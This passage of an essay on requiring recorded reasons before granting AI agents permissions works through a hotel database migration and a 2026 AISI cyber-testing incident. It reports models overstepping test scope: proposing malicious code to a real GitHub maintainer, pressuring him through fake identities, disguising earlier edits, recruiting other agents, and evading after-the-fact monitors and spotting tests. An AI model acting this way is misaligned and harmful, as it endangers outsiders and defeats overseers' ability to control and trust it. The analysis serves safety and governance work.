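The word "representative" is wrong, because the trial covered only the reservations with the earliest arrival dates. A checking program built on a different model could compare the dates in the trial file with those in the whole table and find within seconds that the trial included no arrivals after the next clock change.

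The security team also calls Bakker to ask why the copying tool would take three weeks to build. He doesn't know, because the agent supplied the figure. So the team gives the agent the same planning task 20 times. Its estimates range from four days to five weeks, and it asks for write access to the live tables in 18 of the runs. In another 20 runs, the team tells the agent that the company already has a copying tool, and it still asks for write access in 17.

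The missing tool evidently had little to do with the agent's request. It could still be a good reason for Bakker to grant the access, but he would have to find out how long the tool would really take.

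## Designing the requirement for AI agents

A company needs a way to decide in advance how much explanation to require for each permission. Phoning Tom Bakker and running the same planning task 40 times is justified when an agent will change hotels' live bookings, but it would be absurd for a helper agent that only reads test data.

### Which grants need a written reason

Companies rarely ask for a written reason before giving an employee a login. They can be less strict with people because, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out, an employee who could misuse a login usually has professional duties, a supervisor and a job to lose. A company can't assume that any of these will restrain an agent, so it has to pay more attention to what the agent's login allows.

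The company should ask above all whether someone could undo the worst thing the access allows before it harms anybody. An engineer can change a database table's name back in seconds, but nobody can take back an email that sent a guest's passport number to a stranger.

The requirement should also depend on who would be harmed. The hotels and their guests had no say in Bakker's grant and can't inspect it. A company that risks only its own money should have to explain less.

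Reach is how much the agent could affect before somebody stops it, or roughly:

reach = speed × (time to notice + time to stop)

Better monitoring therefore reduces the reach of a grant even if the login stays the same.

Permissions granted for longer periods should receive more scrutiny, because the facts behind them have more time to change. But a short duration isn't a reason for less scrutiny, since an agent can do permanent damage quickly.

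The company should decide how much justification a grant needs based on what the access allows, not on what the grantor intends. Limits enforced by software should reduce the justification required, but written instructions to the agent should not, because the agent may not follow them. Managers who want less paperwork can then ask for less access.

### Single grants, classes and exceptions

A reason for granting a class of permissions has to hold for cases nobody has seen yet, so it can't rely on facts that are true only this week, as a reason for a single grant can. Besides the conditions that software checks, the class therefore needs an owner, a renewal date and a list of events, such as a new model, that trigger an early review.

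An exception needs a different kind of argument. Suppose the company requires agents to work on copies so that their mistakes don't affect guests. A manager who wants an exception has to explain both why a copy won't do and what else will protect the guests. "The copy would be out of date" explains only the first. If managers keep requesting the same exception, the company should turn it into a class or change the rule.

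Managers will also want to amend grants, and not every change needs a new reason. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* compares two sets of terms by writing A ⪯ B when A is no more permissive than B in any respect. If Bakker's new terms are A and his old ones are B, he is only giving up access and needs no new reason. Some pairs of terms can't be ranked this way. Bakker might offer to cut the write access from two days to one, provided the agent may work through the late afternoon. The new terms would be shorter but would include hours that the old ones excluded, and he should have to explain those hours.

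### Three tiers

| Tier | When it applies | What the grantor writes | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | Someone can quickly undo anything the agent does, it can't harm outsiders, and the grant lasts two weeks at most | The name of the class | Software checks that the grant fits the class, and an auditor samples the results |
| Explained | The grant is neither routine nor dangerous enough for full review | A few sentences on why the agent needs this access for this long | A reviewer reads a sample, usually after access has begun |
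| Reviewed | Outsiders could suffer harm that nobody can undo in time, or the company could lose more than a set amount | A full record with evidence and rejected alternatives | An independent reviewer, before access begins |

An explained grant should move up to full review if it has wide reach or lasts a long time. The company might set the thresholds at a tenth of its customers for reach and three months for duration, then adjust them as it learns which grants cause problems. It shouldn't add up points across the four questions, because a short duration could then offset the risk of an irreversible payment.

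The tier has to reflect everything the agent can do, including through earlier grants. Uchibeke cites work by Bhattarai and Vu on a "Lethal Trifecta" of untrusted inputs, access to private data and the ability to act on the outside world. A manager could request these in three separate grants that each look harmless, so software should set the tier based on the agent's combined permissions.

When a request needs full review, access stays closed until someone answers the request. In an emergency, an on-call reviewer could grant access for a few hours based on a one-sentence reason, and the login would expire unless someone filed a full record the next day.

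These tiers measure something different from the six assurance levels in Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, which establish who is behind an agent. Those levels range from no verification, through a confirmed email address or web domain, to government identification and bank statements. Such checks are useful, but a thoroughly identified company can still give its agent a dangerous login.

### The migration from request to expiry

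Bakker's original request needs full review because it would allow fourteen days of changes to live bookings. He can get most of the work started sooner by splitting the request.

| Access | Tier | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the reservations without guests' names, the read-only helper agent and the $2,000 computing budget | Routine | From day 1, under existing classes |
| Reading the live tables | Explained | Days 5 to 14, with no connection to outside networks |
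| Changing the live tables | Reviewed | Days 5 and 8, from 5 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| Renaming leftover tables | Explained | Two hours on day 9, for the 37 tables no program has read in the past month |
| Deleting tables | None | The agent never gets this permission |

The agent starts working on the copy on the first day while the security team reads the full record. By the fifth day, the second trial has exposed the fault in the arrival times and the agent has fixed it, so the review does not delay the work.

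The login system opens write access at 5 a.m. on the fifth day and closes it at 3 p.m. Two such days give the agent 20 hours for a job that should take 11. The hours avoid the nightly backup and the late-afternoon rush.

On the ninth day the agent renames the 37 unused tables. The grant doesn't cover the three that programs still read, including the room assignments, so the agent can't change them. When the vendor replaces the model on the tenth day, the login system suspends the agent's remaining access. Bakker reruns the company's tests and adds two sentences to restore it.

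The last access expires on the fourteenth day. Bakker then adds a closing note, separate from his original reasons, that compares his predictions with what happened. The conversion took twelve and a half hours instead of the predicted eleven, and no hotel complained. Two days later an engineer deletes the renamed tables. The next manager who plans a migration can start from Bakker's actual figures.

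### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents much more dangerous access than Bakker's. It wanted to measure how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with open internet access and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off.

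In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way in through a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It proposed a malicious change to the project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

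AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI stresses that such tests used weaker safeguards than ordinary users get.

Anthropic confirms that the open internet connection was deliberate and standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) focuses on the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended. AISI's August report explains more about why the institute allowed these conditions.

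| Condition | Explanation AISI gives | What a reviewer could have asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open internet access | The agent needed to download tools, and a human attacker would have the internet | Does the agent need to post anything, or only to download? |
| Filters switched off | The test was meant to show the most a model can do | Does it need open internet access at the same time? |
| No instruction to leave outsiders alone | It wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed one | Has anyone checked this with the new model? |
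| No live monitoring of the test | None | How long could an agent act before someone stopped it? |

The two explanations for internet access justify different permissions. An agent doesn't need to open accounts or send messages to download tools, but the goal of giving it everything a human attacker has would justify much wider access. If staff had needed to write down one reason and fit the access to it, they might have noticed the difference.

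Under the tier scheme, this grant needs full review because its reach was enormous and nobody could be sure of undoing an attack on strangers. That holds even though AISI says the misconduct lasted only four days. It began on July 25, and security staff noticed it on July 28, when data left through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour, so nearly all of the exposure came from the delay in noticing.

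The tier should also cover agents that can help one another. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A reviewer who considered each run separately would have missed this.

### What a recorded reason could have changed

AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and its main mistake, which it admits, was that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In effect, it relied on an old justification for a whole class of grants. AISI doesn't say in its report who made the judgment or whether anyone wrote it down.

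A rule requiring the justification to be renewed whenever the model changed would have been the most useful part of a duty to give reasons. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8% of samples, and Mythos 5 did so in 60%. A justification based on the older model would have been badly wrong for the newer one. Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5 almost never did this, but they also realized more often that their alignment was being tested, so the results may overstate how much safer they are.

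A reviewer might also have noticed that AISI was making an exception to its own practice. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says that it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, that it now has them for cyber tests too, and that by October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations. But that work took about two months and help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A reviewer who had objected in July would probably have been asking for a long delay, which managers tend to resist.

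Staff could also have written a reason that would have passed review. They could have said that a realistic test needs the internet, that other evaluators allow it, and that earlier models had behaved well, which would have sounded sensible to a reviewer from the same field. AISI didn't anticipate behavior this severe, so its staff couldn't have recorded the risk. The reason for internet access also wouldn't have revealed that, in some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

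A stated reason would not have restrained the model either. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its own work to make clear that the maintainer was a real person, then let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such edits, it still attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). An explicit instruction, which AISI hadn't given, evidently helps a great deal, but it fails too often to be relied on as a safeguard.

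Some dangerous access is granted by accident. In September, Anthropic described four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Nobody could have given a reason for this access because it was unintended. A written record of the intended access might still have helped if software had checked it against the actual connection before the test began.

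### Why not rely on technical limits?

Many security engineers would conclude that AISI needed a better firewall, and that written explanations of why it lacked one are a distraction. Strong evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Uchibeke cites a system that raised models' compliance with policies from 48% to 93% by checking their actions against written rules. AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

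The engineers are right that written text does not stop an agent. If a company can provide either written text or enforced limits, but not both, it should choose the limits. The tiers therefore give credit for enforced limits but not for instructions.

Someone has to decide what limits to set. AISI knew how to restrict network access but had chosen not to in this kind of test. It decided poorly where to apply its controls, and stated reasons are meant to improve such decisions.

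Reasons also help people choose the right limit. Someone at AISI who had written "to download tools" could have seen that the agent needed to read from GitHub but not to post there. The more obvious limit was a list of approved websites, like the allowed domains in Uchibeke's sample passport. That list would probably have included GitHub, which the agent used for its attack, because programmers share many of their tools there.

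Some requirements are also too vague for software to enforce. A program can check a recipient's address but can't reliably tell whether a message is manipulative. Uchibeke's system doesn't protect against authorized actions with harmful side effects. Someone has to decide whether the agent should have the authority to take those actions at all.

### Why not audit outcomes instead?

Another objection is that a company should care about what its agents do, not how well its managers write. An auditor can count errors, compare departments and tighten the rules for managers whose agents cause trouble, and results are harder to fake than reasons. Zhao makes the related point that finding out what an agent did requires a record of the run, because its configuration shows only what it could do.

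This objection holds for routine grants. A company makes thousands of them, mistakes do little harm, and a sample of results will soon show whether a class of grants is safe. The scheme therefore does not require a reason for each one.

Auditing permissions by their results is much weaker for rare and serious harm. Suppose a permission leads to a disaster once in 1,000 grants and a company makes 100 such grants a year. The chance of a year without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a new model makes the permission four times as dangerous, that chance is still 67%. An auditor could wait years before detecting the change from results.

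Outcomes also depend on luck. AISI found no real-world harm from its test, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance. One member of the public was suspicious of the malicious code and opened it in an isolated environment; someone less careful might have run it on an ordinary computer. A reviewer could have found the decision reckless even though no harm followed.

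Outcome audits can miss incidents or find them too late. Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. Its next search covered about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic also found that monitors reading the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught such behavior. At AISI, that kind of monitoring would probably have helped more than any written reason.

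The two methods work best together. The document-emailing agent in Zhao's example can write to any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. An outcome audit would find nothing wrong until the agent wrote to a stranger, but anyone who compared its settings with the stated purpose could see the excess immediately. Outcomes also help in judging stated reasons, because closing notes like Bakker's let an auditor check which managers' predictions come true.

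### Liability and evasion

A company's lawyers may dislike a requirement to put reasons in writing. If Bakker writes that a missing table would stop hotels from checking guests in, and an agent then deletes a table, a hotel that sues can use his words to prove that the company knew of the danger. Managers who understand this will write as little as possible, settle the real questions by phone, or have a lawyer draft reasons that admit nothing.

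The company can't fully solve this, because a court can order it to hand over the record even if it has promised not to blame candid managers. AISI's frankness about its own misjudgment is encouraging, but AISI is a public body whose job is to expose such problems, and a business with angry customers has more to lose by being frank.

Still, the record may also help the company in court. Bakker's record would show that he knew about the danger and withheld the deletion permission from the agent. A record is damaging when it shows that the company identified a serious risk and did nothing about it. It's hard to sympathize with a company that would rather not have recorded that risk, since the hotel would have suffered the same harm with less chance of proving why.

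Some forms of evasion are easy to block. If the login system won't issue a credential without a record, a manager can't skip writing one. Software can also find any credential that an agent is using without a record, including logins borrowed from engineers. It is much harder to stop people from writing empty reasons when their lawyers advise it. The best protection may be to ask narrow factual questions, such as how long a restoration takes, rather than ask for an essay on everything that might go wrong.

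### Who may see the reasons

Internal reviewers need the full record and its sources, because they can't test a reason they see only in summary. Sensitive material could be handled as it was in the investigations of the AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an agreement that let a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive information.

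Outside investigators should get the full record after a serious incident. For its four incidents, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a company with more to hide could refuse, which is a good argument for giving regulators a legal right to the records of reviewed grants.

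Regulators would learn most from the justifications for whole classes of permissions and from the exceptions, and they don't need thousands of notes about test data. These records would be especially useful if regulators could compare them across several companies. AISI's settings were common practice among evaluators, so a reviewer inside any one organization had little reason to question them. A regulator that saw the same assumption in ten files could ask whether anyone had tested it on the latest models.

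Outsiders who may be affected need less detail, but earlier. The hotel company could tell its customers that an AI agent will change their bookings on two particular days, why it can't use a copy, and whom to call. A hotel expecting 600 conference guests on the eighth day might ask for another date. Bakker couldn't have known about the conference, so the notice would also improve his decision. If something goes wrong, the affected hotels should also receive the reasons for the grant, except for anything that would help an intruder.

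The GitHub maintainer is a harder case, because nobody could have known in advance whom the agent would target. AISI told GitHub about the attack before publishing its report, and worked with GitHub to notify the users involved and remove what the agent had left behind. Before the test, AISI could only have published a general statement, for instance that it gives hacking agents open internet access, with the purpose and limits of that access. GitHub might have objected to that, since some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

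Wider access to the record makes candor harder, because a manager who expects customers to read every word will write for them. The company should have the manager write the internal record first, then prepare a shorter version for outsiders from it. An auditor who can see both should check that the shorter version doesn't give a different reason.
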